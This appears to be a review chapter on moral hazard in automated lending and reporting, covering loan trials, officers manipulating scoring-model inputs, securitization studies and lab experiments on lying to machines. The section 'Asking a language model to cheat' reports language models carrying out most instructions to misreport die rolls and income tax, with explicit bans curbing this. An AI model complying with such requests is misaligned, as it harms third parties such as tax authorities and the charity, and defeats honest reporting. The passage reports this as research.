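### The dealers on both sides of the trial

A trial inside one firm can show what happens when that firm changes who decides and keeps everything else the same. This is also its main limitation for studying where moral hazard goes. Dealers sent in the applications on both sides of the trial, and a dealer profits when the car sells, while the lender bears the loss if the borrower stops paying. The underwriters only judged what others had supplied, unlike the officers whom Berg and colleagues studied, who typed in applicants' data themselves.

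If some dealers inflated incomes, random assignment would have spread the false figures evenly between the human underwriters and the program, so they could not explain why the program did better. The trial could not detect them either. The dealers did not know that a program was handling half of their applications, so they could not learn which figures led to approval and adjust theirs. After a full and public switch they could, and the program might then perform worse than it did in the trial. Freddie Mac's back-test also could not measure the effect of such adjustments.

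The lender securitized its loans, so investors were also exposed to losses. The trial measured how profitable the loans were, but not whether the lender took less care because it could pass on some of the risk. The results therefore support the view that replacing underwriters reduces the harm from their own incentives, but cannot show whether dealers or the lender would take advantage of the change.

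### Officers who can overrule the model

Many lenders let a model advise and a person decide, so the person's incentives can still affect the decision. Chen and colleagues study a Chinese company that has used three arrangements. Its loan officers decided alone until 2020, and an AI system then decided alone until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates and competition increased, the company brought officers back to make the final decision using the AI system's recommendations.

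An employee called a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the application form. The AI system combines the form with more than 20,000 variables from other sources and recommends an approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour and can change any part of the recommendation.

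The officers often overrode the AI system, which had advised against 61 percent of the 18,490 approved loans in the 2024 sample. They also lent more, charged less and allowed more time to repay than it recommended. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and that following the AI system would have earned 12,109 yuan. But the officers reduced profit on about 43 percent of the loans. They added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as a son's willingness to help repay his father's debt.

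Loan officers added less value when they had a reason to be lenient or could not easily observe the people supplying the data. The company expects loan officers to visit customer officers and check that they don't misrepresent applications, but such visits are harder in remote provinces. It also displays each loan officer's approvals on a large screen, which puts pressure on anyone who falls behind. In July 2024 the company introduced a formal policy for evaluating loan officers, which gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on those loans over the previous 12 months. Before then, the company had not explicitly counted loan quality in its evaluations.

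The next table, based on figures from Chen and colleagues, shows how much lower the officers' contribution to profit was in each situation, as a percentage of the amount borrowed.

| Situation | January to June 2024 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer and borrower come from the same province | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Loan officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | 0.60 | 0.94 |

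After the change, the first two effects became too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of falling behind grew, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation. Counting defaults seems to have curbed favoritism and careless checking, but not the pressure to approve. But there was no comparison group, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at around the same time, which could explain some of the improvement.

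The profit figures are also less reliable than those from the car lender's trial, because nobody knows how the loans would have performed on the AI system's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that the same borrowers would have defaulted either way. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that this assumption hides the most harmful decisions. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't repay it, the calculation counts the smaller loan as a default too. Liu also notes that the study includes only approved loans, which could exaggerate the value of soft information if officers approve applicants mainly when they have heard something favorable. But he thinks the omission may lead the study to underestimate the harm from favoritism and weak monitoring.

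Two field experiments suggest that human discretion can still improve lending decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) studied 428 lenders that relied heavily on a machine-generated credit model, and gave a randomly chosen half more freedom to depart from it. According to Chen and colleagues, this reduced credit risk on average. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes an experiment in which loan evaluators improved on an accurate model by correcting a few of its mistakes, but made decisions worse when they disagreed with it frequently. Seeing the model's reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases to correct.

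How people are paid can affect whether they want to see those reasons. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers often overrode an AI system when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. When their bonus depended on repayment, they still asked for the system's predictions but avoided the explanations. Paying officers for loan quality protects the lender's money, but it can also give them a reason not to learn how the model treats applicants.

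### Automated lending in the pandemic

The car lender's trial ended before the Covid-19 pandemic, in a period when old loans were a fairly good guide to new ones. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines American car loans from before and after the pandemic began. Its data come from disclosures that US regulations require for securitized car loans, and they record whether a person or an automated system approved each loan.

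Lenders did not assign these loans to automated or human underwriting at random, so Khoei uses credit scores at which a lender's share of automated approvals jumps, and compares loans to borrowers just above and just below them, who are otherwise similar. Before the pandemic, automated and human approvals performed about equally well. Afterwards, defaults rose on the automated loans relative to those approved by humans. Lenders that had automated all of their underwriting also did worse than those that used both methods, particularly with borrowers who had low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car.

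Those borrowers resemble the ones with whom the program in the earlier trial had its greatest advantage. Khoei attributes the difference to people adapting faster. Human underwriters approved smaller loans with shorter terms, and they could allow for credit scores that were inflated because lenders had let borrowers postpone payments. The automated systems kept applying patterns from before the pandemic. The comparison between lenders is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because lenders that automate everything may differ from the rest in other ways.

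When a model fails because the world has changed, the lender's response could be evidence of moral hazard, though the failure itself is not. Interest rates rose on automated loans relative to human-approved ones, and Khoei concludes that fully automated lenders passed part of the cost of their models' errors on to borrowers. Updating a model and hiring underwriters both take time, so the lenders may have had few better options at first. But they had less reason to hurry because borrowers were paying higher rates and investors held claims on the loans. Comparing these loans with ones that lenders kept on their own books could show whether lenders corrected their models sooner when the losses were their own.

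## A bank's log of what loan officers typed into the scoring model

Unlike the car lender's underwriters, the loan officers at the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied entered figures into a model, which judged the applications. The bank kept every set of figures they tried, including those that failed.

The bank's log covers 242,011 applications for loans of €2,000 to €50,000 between May 2008 and June 2010, handled by 5,634 officers in more than 1,000 branches. The model rated each application from 1 (safest) to 24, and the system rejected any rated worse than the cut-off. Officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the figures and submit them again. They ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. More than half of the applications had only one trial, and one had 69.

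Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary based on how much they lent, regardless of whether borrowers repaid.

The model added up five scores and converted the total into a probability of default (PD):

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)),

where α is a constant and a higher score means a safer borrower. The officer had most control over the financial score, which depended on the applicant's assets, liabilities, monthly income and monthly costs. The other four scores reflected personal details such as age, the applicant's account activity, earlier loans from the bank, and a rating from Schufa, a credit bureau. Those were much harder to change.

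### Five trials in thirteen minutes

Berg and colleagues illustrate the process with an application for €4,000 on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was a rating of 11. The officer recorded assets of €1,800 and monthly costs of €1,080 in every trial and changed only the income and liabilities.

| Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
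| 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

Two ratios largely determined the financial score: assets divided by liabilities, and the difference between income and costs divided by liabilities. Adding €50 to the income raised the second ratio only from 3.6 to 3.8 percent. Cutting the liabilities to €10,000 raised it to 8.7 percent and raised the first ratio from 7.8 to 18 percent. An officer who wanted a better rating therefore had good reason to change the liabilities first.

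The recorded liabilities fell by €13,000, rose by €9,000 and fell by €9,000 again, all within two minutes. This looks more like the officer trying to find out how small an understatement would be enough than an honest correction, though the customer might have shown that he had paid off an old loan.

### Correction or manipulation

One suspicious file proves little, so Berg and colleagues searched the whole log for patterns that honest corrections could not explain. They began with the number of trials. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from a rating of 14 to 11, so applications rated 12, 13 or 14 passed before the change and failed after it.

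| Rating in the first trial | Average trials before January 2009 | Average trials after |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 before the cut-off changed, and between 11 and 12 afterwards. Officers also made fewer attempts on applications with a first rating of 15, which were now further from the cut-off. In the car lender's trial, the bunching at a limit disappeared under automation, but the underwriters there had no access to the data.

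Officers ran more trials for larger loans, which earned them larger bonuses. They ran fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that the officers could not change.

These patterns are consistent with manipulation, but an honest officer might also produce them by rechecking the figures after a rejection and leaving approved applications alone. Such an officer would run more trials just beyond the cut-off, wherever the bank set it.

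The changes to the data support the same conclusion. Roughly 5,600 applications, about 16 percent of those that failed their first trial, had passed by their last. Their improvement came from the financial score. This score rose more than six times as much among applications that first failed as among those that passed on the first trial, while the Schufa score hardly moved. But incomes and expenses are also the entries where an officer is most likely to find honest mistakes.

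Defaults are a better test of whether officers were correcting errors. If they were, the final figures should be accurate, and a loan that reached a given rating on the fourth trial should be as safe as one that received it on the first. The next table shows the percentage of loans that defaulted within 12 months.

| Final rating | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Before January 2009** | | |
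| 12 | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| 13 | 7.76 | 6.35 |
| 14 (cut-off) | 7.09 | 12.15 |
| **After January 2009** | | |
| 9 | 2.77 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| 11 (cut-off) | 7.83 | 10.11 |

Loans with repeated scoring trials had clearly higher default rates only at the cut-off, and this pattern also moved when the bank changed the cut-off. The true gap in default rates is probably larger, because the middle column includes loans that failed once and passed on the second attempt.

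Berg and colleagues also tested whether the first rating and the later change in it predicted default. Only the first rating did, so a borrower whose rating improved from 12 to 11 was no safer than the original entries had implied. They mention this result without publishing the estimates, so it is harder to assess than the default rates in the table.

Loans defaulted more often when the officer had rushed from one trial to the next, and also when the officer had reduced the recorded liabilities or costs. Raising assets or income made no clear difference, probably because officers needed documents to add income or assets but not to leave out a debt or an expense. Among loans with the same final rating, a 20 percent cut in recorded costs was associated with a default rate about half a percentage point higher. The average default rate was 2.5 percent.

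Some officers may have believed every figure they entered. A family's living costs are partly an estimate, and an officer who revises the estimate after each rejection and stops at the first approval will tend to settle on a figure that is too low. Nobody can tell from the log whether an officer did this or lied. Revising in good faith is still misreporting, because the officer selects the figure that gets the loan approved, and the bank loses just as much.

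### What the log leaves out

Most officers did not know that the bank kept their earlier trials, so they had little reason to disguise the first one. If they had adjusted their first entries to get past the cut-off, first ratings should have bunched on the passing side. Berg and colleagues found no sign of bunching, although their margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate amount.

The test would probably stop working if officers learned of the log, because they could work out the necessary figures on paper first. Berg and colleagues found that loans from officers who had run many trials in the previous three months defaulted more often, even after controlling for each loan's rating and number of trials. They suspect that experienced officers knew which figures to change, so some may have needed few trials.

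In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were behind in their lending did more of it towards the end of the year, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

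The bank checked documents at random, and officers mostly changed figures where a check was least likely to catch the change. The earlier inspection arithmetic predicts this when the chance of discovery differs between figures. But if an applicant hid a debt from the officer, the first entry in the log would be false but look like an honest starting point.

The study also has no comparison group in which officers decided by their own judgment, so it can't establish whether the model reduced moral hazard overall. But it provides strong evidence that moral hazard persists when people who no longer make the decision still enter the model's inputs and earn the bonus.

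Berg's *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014) comes closer to measuring what human judgment adds. He studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers, who were paid by volume, entered the data, and a system calculated a rating. Officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary, who saw the documents but never spoke to the borrower. One risk manager turned down a loan for an old house because the application included no money for repairs the house obviously needed.

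From May 2009, the bank required this review for more applications. Among loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property's value, 4.4 percent of those rated 5, which needed no review, defaulted within two years. Only 2.5 percent of those rated 6, which did need review, defaulted in that time, although a rating of 6 indicated higher risk.

Officers could have changed their figures to avoid the review, which would have distorted the comparison. Berg therefore used each officer's first entries to work out which applications should have gone to a risk manager. This lowered the estimated reduction in defaults slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. The result suggests that a human reviewer with different incentives can catch problems that a model and an officer paid by loan volume let through. It does not compare a model with a human underwriter, because a model had rated every application.

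Other lenders can look for the same signs if their systems keep every submission. George (2014), in *Limits to Running AUS Transactions*, notes that American mortgage guidelines generally set no limit on how often a lender may resubmit a loan to systems such as Desktop Underwriter. Lenders can have good reasons to resubmit, for instance when an applicant's verified income differs from the stated one. But George warns that many resubmissions may be a sign of manipulated data, and recommends that staff write a note explaining each one. The default rates at the European bank suggest that lenders should look first at loans that only just passed after several attempts.

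### Banks that changed ratings before sharing them

A lender can also supply false data to its competitors. Many countries have a public credit registry, a database through which lenders must share information about their borrowers. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) studies the one run by Argentina's central bank. Banks reported a rating from 1 to 5 for each business borrower. Ratings of 3 or worse depended largely on missed payments, but a bank could choose freely between 1 and 2. The choice was informative, since 21 percent of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6 percent of those rated 1.

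Until 1998 the central bank shared these ratings with other lenders only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 or was in default. In April it announced it would also share the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, and it began in July. For three months, banks knew that competitors would soon see their ratings of these borrowers but could not yet see anyone else's. Any unusual changes in that period could not be a response to other banks' ratings.

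Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000 with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000 and whose ratings other banks could already see. A good customer's only lender can charge more than a competitive rate as long as rivals don't know how safe the customer is. Before the first group's ratings were also shared, banks became 3 percentage points more likely to downgrade such customers from 1 to 2; the usual rate of these downgrades was 1.6 percent. Local banks, which tend to know most about their customers, accounted for the whole effect.

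Banks had the opposite incentive with weak borrowers who owed money to several banks, because a bad rating might prompt the other lenders to withdraw their loans and push the borrower into default. Banks became 8.9 percentage points more likely to upgrade these borrowers from 2 to 1.

Default rates for borrowers rated 1 and 2 moved closer together, so the ratings became less informative. An honest review before publication could also have changed many ratings, but it should have made them more accurate. Giannetti and colleagues also found no extra downgrades to 3 or worse, which would have suggested that the smaller borrowers were in real trouble. However, the number of borrowers is small, and the researchers' simplest comparison of single-lender customers is only weakly significant.

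The central bank audited a random sample of each bank's ratings every month, but an auditor would have had trouble proving that a borrower deserved a 1 and not a 2. The upgrades and downgrades also partly cancelled out, so the average rating showed little sign of them.

These ratings came from human judgment, unlike those at the European bank, and there was no log of discarded attempts. They are relevant because a lender's scoring model may rely on data from other lenders, whose interests differ from those of its own loan officers. A loan officer on commission wants applicants to look safe, but a bank may want its best customers to look risky to other lenders. A check only for errors that make borrowers look safer would miss those downgrades. The downgrades in Argentina also hurt customers. Once foreign banks could see the ratings, they lent more to good borrowers who had only one lender,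 but borrowers whose banks had downgraded them just beforehand missed out on this lending and became more dependent on local banks.

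## Experiments on people who report to machines or act through them

The European bank's log shows officers adjusting figures to suit a scoring model, but not whether they would have reported the same figures to a human underwriter. Researchers can make that comparison in a laboratory by keeping the task and the reward fixed and changing only whether a person or a machine receives the report.

### Reporting to a person or to a machine

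In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results online. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs, so a student who claimed ten wins earned 20 francs (about $20) in roughly a quarter of an hour. Nobody else saw the tosses, so nobody could prove that a particular student had lied.

The researchers could still estimate how much a whole group had lied, since honest reports would average 50 percent wins. If students never lie to their own cost, the share of losing tosses that they report as wins is

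m = 2p − 1,

where p is the share of wins reported. A group that reports 62 percent wins has lied about 24 percent of its losing tosses.

| How students reported | Year | Wins reported (%) | Losing tosses misreported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 2013 | 53.5 | 7.0 |
| Voice call with a person | 2014 | 54.0 | 8.0 |
| Written chat with a person | 2013 | 55.9 | 11.8 |
| Online form | 2013 | 62.0 | 24.0 |
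| Online form | 2014 | 61.3 | 22.6 |
| Call to a recorded voice | 2014 | 60.1 | 20.2 |

In an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, Cohn gives the combined rates as 9 percent with a person and 22 percent with a machine. Students lied about as much to a recorded human voice as to a form, but they were almost as honest in a written chat with a person as on a call. Having a person present therefore seems to matter more than hearing a human voice.

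Maréchal and colleagues attribute the difference to embarrassment. Luck alone would give 5.5 percent of students eight or more wins. When students reported to a person, 8.4 percent claimed that many, compared with 20.9 percent when they reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which arouse less suspicion, were about equally common in both cases. The researchers had promised not to question anyone's results, so students who held back with a person were not doing so to avoid questions.

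In a second experiment, 380 new students did the task once under identical conditions and then chose between a call and a form for another round. They split almost evenly, but a student was about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win she had claimed in the first round. A lender that takes applications both in branches and online might therefore find more false figures online, both because the form makes lying easier and because people who intend to lie prefer it.

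Later work only partly confirms these results. In *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024), participants also reported a private random draw. They were more honest with a person than with a chatbot when the other party gave signs of being able to act independently. But they were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a person, which conflicts with the Zurich result. Maréchal and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference between telephone and computer reports. The evidence that people lie more to machines is therefore stronger for chatbots and automated voices than for forms, which many loan applicants use.

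### When the machine can catch a lie

Lenders can check some of what applicants tell them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added checks to a similar task. Each of 170 students at Paderborn University privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, after the experimenter or a computer program had decided whether to check the card. Almost every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

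Larger claims were more likely to trigger a check, and larger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A winner who held a 2 and claimed a 6 faced a 60 percent chance of a check and then a two-thirds chance of a penalty, or 40 percent overall. The penalty cut the prize to €15, so the lie was worth on average

0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60,

compared with €30 for the truth.

When students knew these rules, it made no difference whether a person or a program checked. About 48 percent lied to the person and 49 percent to the program, and their lies were similar in size. When the researchers kept the rules secret, 40 percent lied to the person and 58 percent to the program, a gap that could be due to chance. But the lies to the program were larger, with 47 percent of students facing it claiming a 6, compared with 21 percent of those facing the person.

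Lies were larger when the inspection rules were secret, whether a person or a program did the checking. A lender that hides its rules to discourage misreporting could therefore receive false entries that are further from the truth. However, the comparison between person and program under secret rules includes only 39 liars and needs repeating with a larger group.

### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

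People can also adjust their answers without stating anything a checker could disprove. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them generally described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they believed an AI would value analytical qualities.

In one study, 1,138 people described twice, at least four days apart, how they approach tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average analytical score on the first occasion was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27 percent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. Some of that change in scores is probably noise, since people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice.

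The shift also appeared when more was at stake. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of an advertisement for a real event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average if the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 if it mentioned a human one, although the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which version. In another study, they told participants that an AI would do the first assessment and a person would make the final decision. This reduced the effect but did not remove it.

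No one knows which of these self-descriptions were false. They still count as misreporting in the broad sense, because applicants chose what to show according to who would judge it. The bank's officers could learn from repeated scoring trials, whereas these applicants were guessing and may have guessed wrong. The shift disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider why an AI might be good at the opposite of what they expected. A model fitted to answers written for human recruiters may therefore perform worse as soon as applicants hear about it, even if none of them knows the formula.

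### Cheating through a machine

People can also have a machine misreport for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this. In the first main study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

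One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups used a simple program, and each had a different way of instructing it.

| Who reports the rolls | What a participant must do to cheat | Honest participants (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | 95 |
| A program that follows rules | Specify a false number for a given roll | 75 |
| A program that learns from examples | Choose example records with inflated reports | 50 |
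| A program with a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | 15 |

In a second study, 596 people could report the rolls themselves or use the program. About half used the program, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

To cheat with rules, a participant had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. The cheating was then plain to her and to anyone who read the instruction. "Maximize profit" contains no false statement, and it left the program to work out which numbers to falsify. The participant could tell herself that she had only set a goal, and an outsider would see an ordinary business aim. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioral economist who took no part in the research, told Scientific American that she found this willingness to cheat without openly ordering a lie particularly interesting.

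The 15 percent figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who picked a setting at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the dial's labels, but neither check fully rules out careless choices.

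The result matters for deployers because they usually give a model a goal. A sales director who asks a software team for more approvals doesn't have to mention anybody's income. If the system then learns to favor inflated applications, there may be no written order to accept them.

### Asking a language model to cheat

Köbis and colleagues next asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting die rolls, once for a human assistant and once for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not request significantly more of it from the language model than from the human assistant.

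The researchers gave the writers' instructions to four language models and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by producing the results the writers wanted. They repeated the comparison in a later experiment on income tax, with 695 writers and 869 human assistants. The writers earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

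Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. In the tax task, both people and models declared all the income in response to about 35 percent of these instructions. People compromised by declaring part of the income in another 39 percent of their responses, which the models rarely did. The people writing the instructions also wanted slightly less income declared when the assistant was a machine (82.9 percent on average) than when it was a human (85.0 percent).

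Warnings helped if they were specific and forceful. In the die-roll task, only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own instruction, kept all four models from complying with most requests to cheat. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was enough for GPT-4, the oldest of the four, but not for the others. A deployer could add such a ban automatically, though one that profits from the cheating has little reason to.

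The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. The findings about the people who gave the instructions may stay accurate for longer. In an additional study, participants chose a person or a machine to report for them after seeing how each had reported in the past. They preferred those with dishonest records, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A firm that chooses among models by the profit each has produced could likewise select a dishonest one without asking how it made the profit.

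### Blame after a machine's mistake

If people blame a manager less for a machine's mistakes than for her own, she has a reason to automate even when the machine is no better. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten picture puzzles and then decided whether a stranger's payment would depend on their own work or a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The stranger could then raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to €4.

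After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received an average reward of €1.30, while those who had relied on their own work received €0.85. When the substitute was a person, the averages were €0.83 for people who had relied on the substitute and €0.73 for those who had relied on their own work. Only the difference for the algorithm was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment.

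The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the study did not test whether the two gaps differed. The difference between them is only about 35 cents, which could easily be due to chance, judging by the reported significance levels. When the outcome was good, users of the algorithm also received 32 cents more than people who did their own work, although this gap was not significant. Participants may simply have approved of using an algorithm. There was little sign that anyone used it to escape blame, since 56 percent handed the task to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, and chance could explain that difference too.

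Other studies had different results. Feier and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and blamed those who supervised an AI less than those who worked only with other people. They also cite an experiment in which sharing a decision with a machine did not significantly change how responsible people felt. Madeleine Elish warns of the opposite problem, in which human operators take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

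*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that participants held selfish decision makers more responsible if they had followed advice from an AI than if they had followed a person's. Participants punished them equally in both cases, but were more lenient towards those who had received selfish advice and harsher towards those who had ignored advice to be generous.

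The results may conflict because Feier and colleagues' participants could hand the decision over completely, whereas a person with an adviser still makes it. If so, a loan officer who follows a model's recommendation would get less protection from it than a bank that automates the whole decision, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements.

### From small stakes to firms

The most that a participant could gain by lying ranged from 25 cents in the die-roll task to a small chance of an extra €60 in Paderborn. An officer at the European bank had a much larger bonus to tempt him. He also risked his job, and his colleagues might disapprove or show him how to lie. So nobody can work out from these experiments how much more an officer would lie to a machine than to a person.

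According to Köbis and colleagues, cheating on dice tasks predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling, and Maréchal and colleagues cite similar evidence linking cheating on coin-toss tasks to absence from work. These findings suggest that the tasks can identify dishonest people, but they do not establish that replacing a person with a machine would change behavior by the same amount outside the laboratory.

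Evidence from taxi rides fits the laboratory pattern but has other possible explanations. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a study in which, when Uber's prices were temporarily high, Uber drivers took more detours at passengers' expense than conventional taxi drivers, even though Uber tracked its drivers more closely. The two groups were also paid under different rules, so the software may not have caused the difference.

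The people who received reports in these experiments gained nothing from a lie. In lending, an applicant may report their income to a broker on commission, who could welcome an inflated figure or even suggest it. Replacing the broker with an online form might make the applicant less embarrassed to lie, but it would also remove someone with a reason to help them do it. The experiments did not include such a person, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

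## Natural experiments in securitized mortgages

During the American mortgage boom of the early 2000s, lenders could profit from a loan and then sell it, leaving the risk to investors. The stakes were far larger than in any laboratory experiment, but researchers could not randomly choose which loans lenders sold. They looked instead for natural experiments, in which an outside rule or event treats nearly identical cases differently.

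### More defaults above the cut-off

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used a FICO score of 620 as such a rule. They compared subprime loans made to borrowers who scored just above 620 with loans made to borrowers who scored just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often, even though a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619.

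"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" argues that investors had adopted a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily above it. A lender could expect to sell a loan to an applicant at 621, but was more likely to keep a loan to one at 619. Because investors paid only for hard information, such as credit scores, learning anything else about a borrower was worthwhile mainly for loans the lender might keep, so the lender screened the applicant at 619 more carefully. If this explanation is right, the extra defaults among loans just above 620 are a direct measure of moral hazard.

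An earlier draft of the study (April 2008) covers more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 and concentrates on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. Investors held more than twice as many of these loans just above the credit score cut-off of 620 as just below it. The default rate within two years averaged 5 percent and was about 1 percentage point higher just above the cut-off than just below it. Loan terms and recorded borrower characteristics were similar on both sides.

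Loans with full documentation had a different cut-off, at 600. The number of securitized loans doubled there too, but defaults did not rise significantly. This fits the explanation, because a lender that already has proof of income and savings has less to gain from soft information.

Defaults also jumped at a cut-off at the European bank, but loan officers there had changed the figures. A FICO score comes from a credit bureau, and Keys and colleagues note that a borrower usually needs three to six months to improve it. The scores therefore seemed accurate, and the jump in mortgage defaults seemed to come only from lenders' carelessness.

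### The objection that lenders had their own cut-off

The argument assumes that lenders treated borrowers differently at 620 only because loans above it were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute this. Freddie Mac had sent its 1995 letter about the 660 and 620 cut-offs directly to lenders, and Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Lenders that sold loans to the two companies were contractually obliged to follow it. Neither company refused loans below 620, so the cut-off affected only how carefully lenders were supposed to check applications.

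Underwriting software spread the 620 rule further. Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter produced risk estimates that changed smoothly with credit score, but extra rules made approval noticeably less likely at 619 than at 620. Applications the software did not approve went to a human underwriter, who might ask about savings or irregular income or interview the applicant. Lenders used the same programs for loans they kept and loans they sold to private investors.

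A cut-off like this can cause a jump in defaults even if the lender keeps every loan. Bubb and Kaufman show why with a model in which a review has a fixed cost. Suppose that a review costs $500, catches half of the applicants who would default, and saves $20,000 for each one it catches. It pays for itself if more than 5 percent of applicants would default, since

0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500.

At a score where 5.1 percent of applicants would default, the lender reviews everyone, and only about 2.6 percent of the loans it makes default. At a slightly higher score, where 4.9 percent would default, it skips the review, and 4.9 percent of its loans default. The default rate nearly doubles at the cut-off even though the lender has acted sensibly with its own money.

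Bubb and Kaufman then checked whether loans at 620 and above were more likely to be sold. The main data Keys and colleagues used contained only securitized loans, so they could show that the number of loans sold jumped but not that the share of loans sold did. If a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 90, then makes 200 at 620 and sells 180, the number sold doubles while the chance of a sale stays at 90 percent. The lender's incentive to be careful depends on that chance.

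Their own data came from companies that collect mortgage payments and included loans that lenders had kept. The table gives the changes at each cut-off for loans made between 2003 and 2007. Default here means falling at least 61 days behind within three years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy loans above a legal size limit, so almost all buyers of the larger loans were private.

| Loans and cut-off | Change in default rate (percentage points) | Change in share sold (percentage points) |
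|---|---|---|
| Within the size limit, 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Within the size limit, 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Above the size limit, 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Above the size limit, 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

Defaults jumped in every row, but the share of loans sold rose clearly in only one, and even that increase may not have caused the extra defaults. If lenders screen applicants with scores below 620 more closely, they know more about those loans than buyers do, so buyers may be wary and purchase fewer of them. Screening would then explain why more loans were sold above 620.

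### The reply and the answer to it

Keys, Seru and Vig defended the result in a 2012 reply in the *Review of Financial Studies*. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, describe and answer an earlier version of it. By their account, Keys, Seru and Vig divide mortgages into two markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors. They argue that only private investors used 620 as a buying rule, and only for low-documentation loans, so combining the markets would hide a real jump in sales. When they separate the markets, both defaults and the share of loans sold jump for low-documentation loans in the private market, and neither jumps elsewhere.

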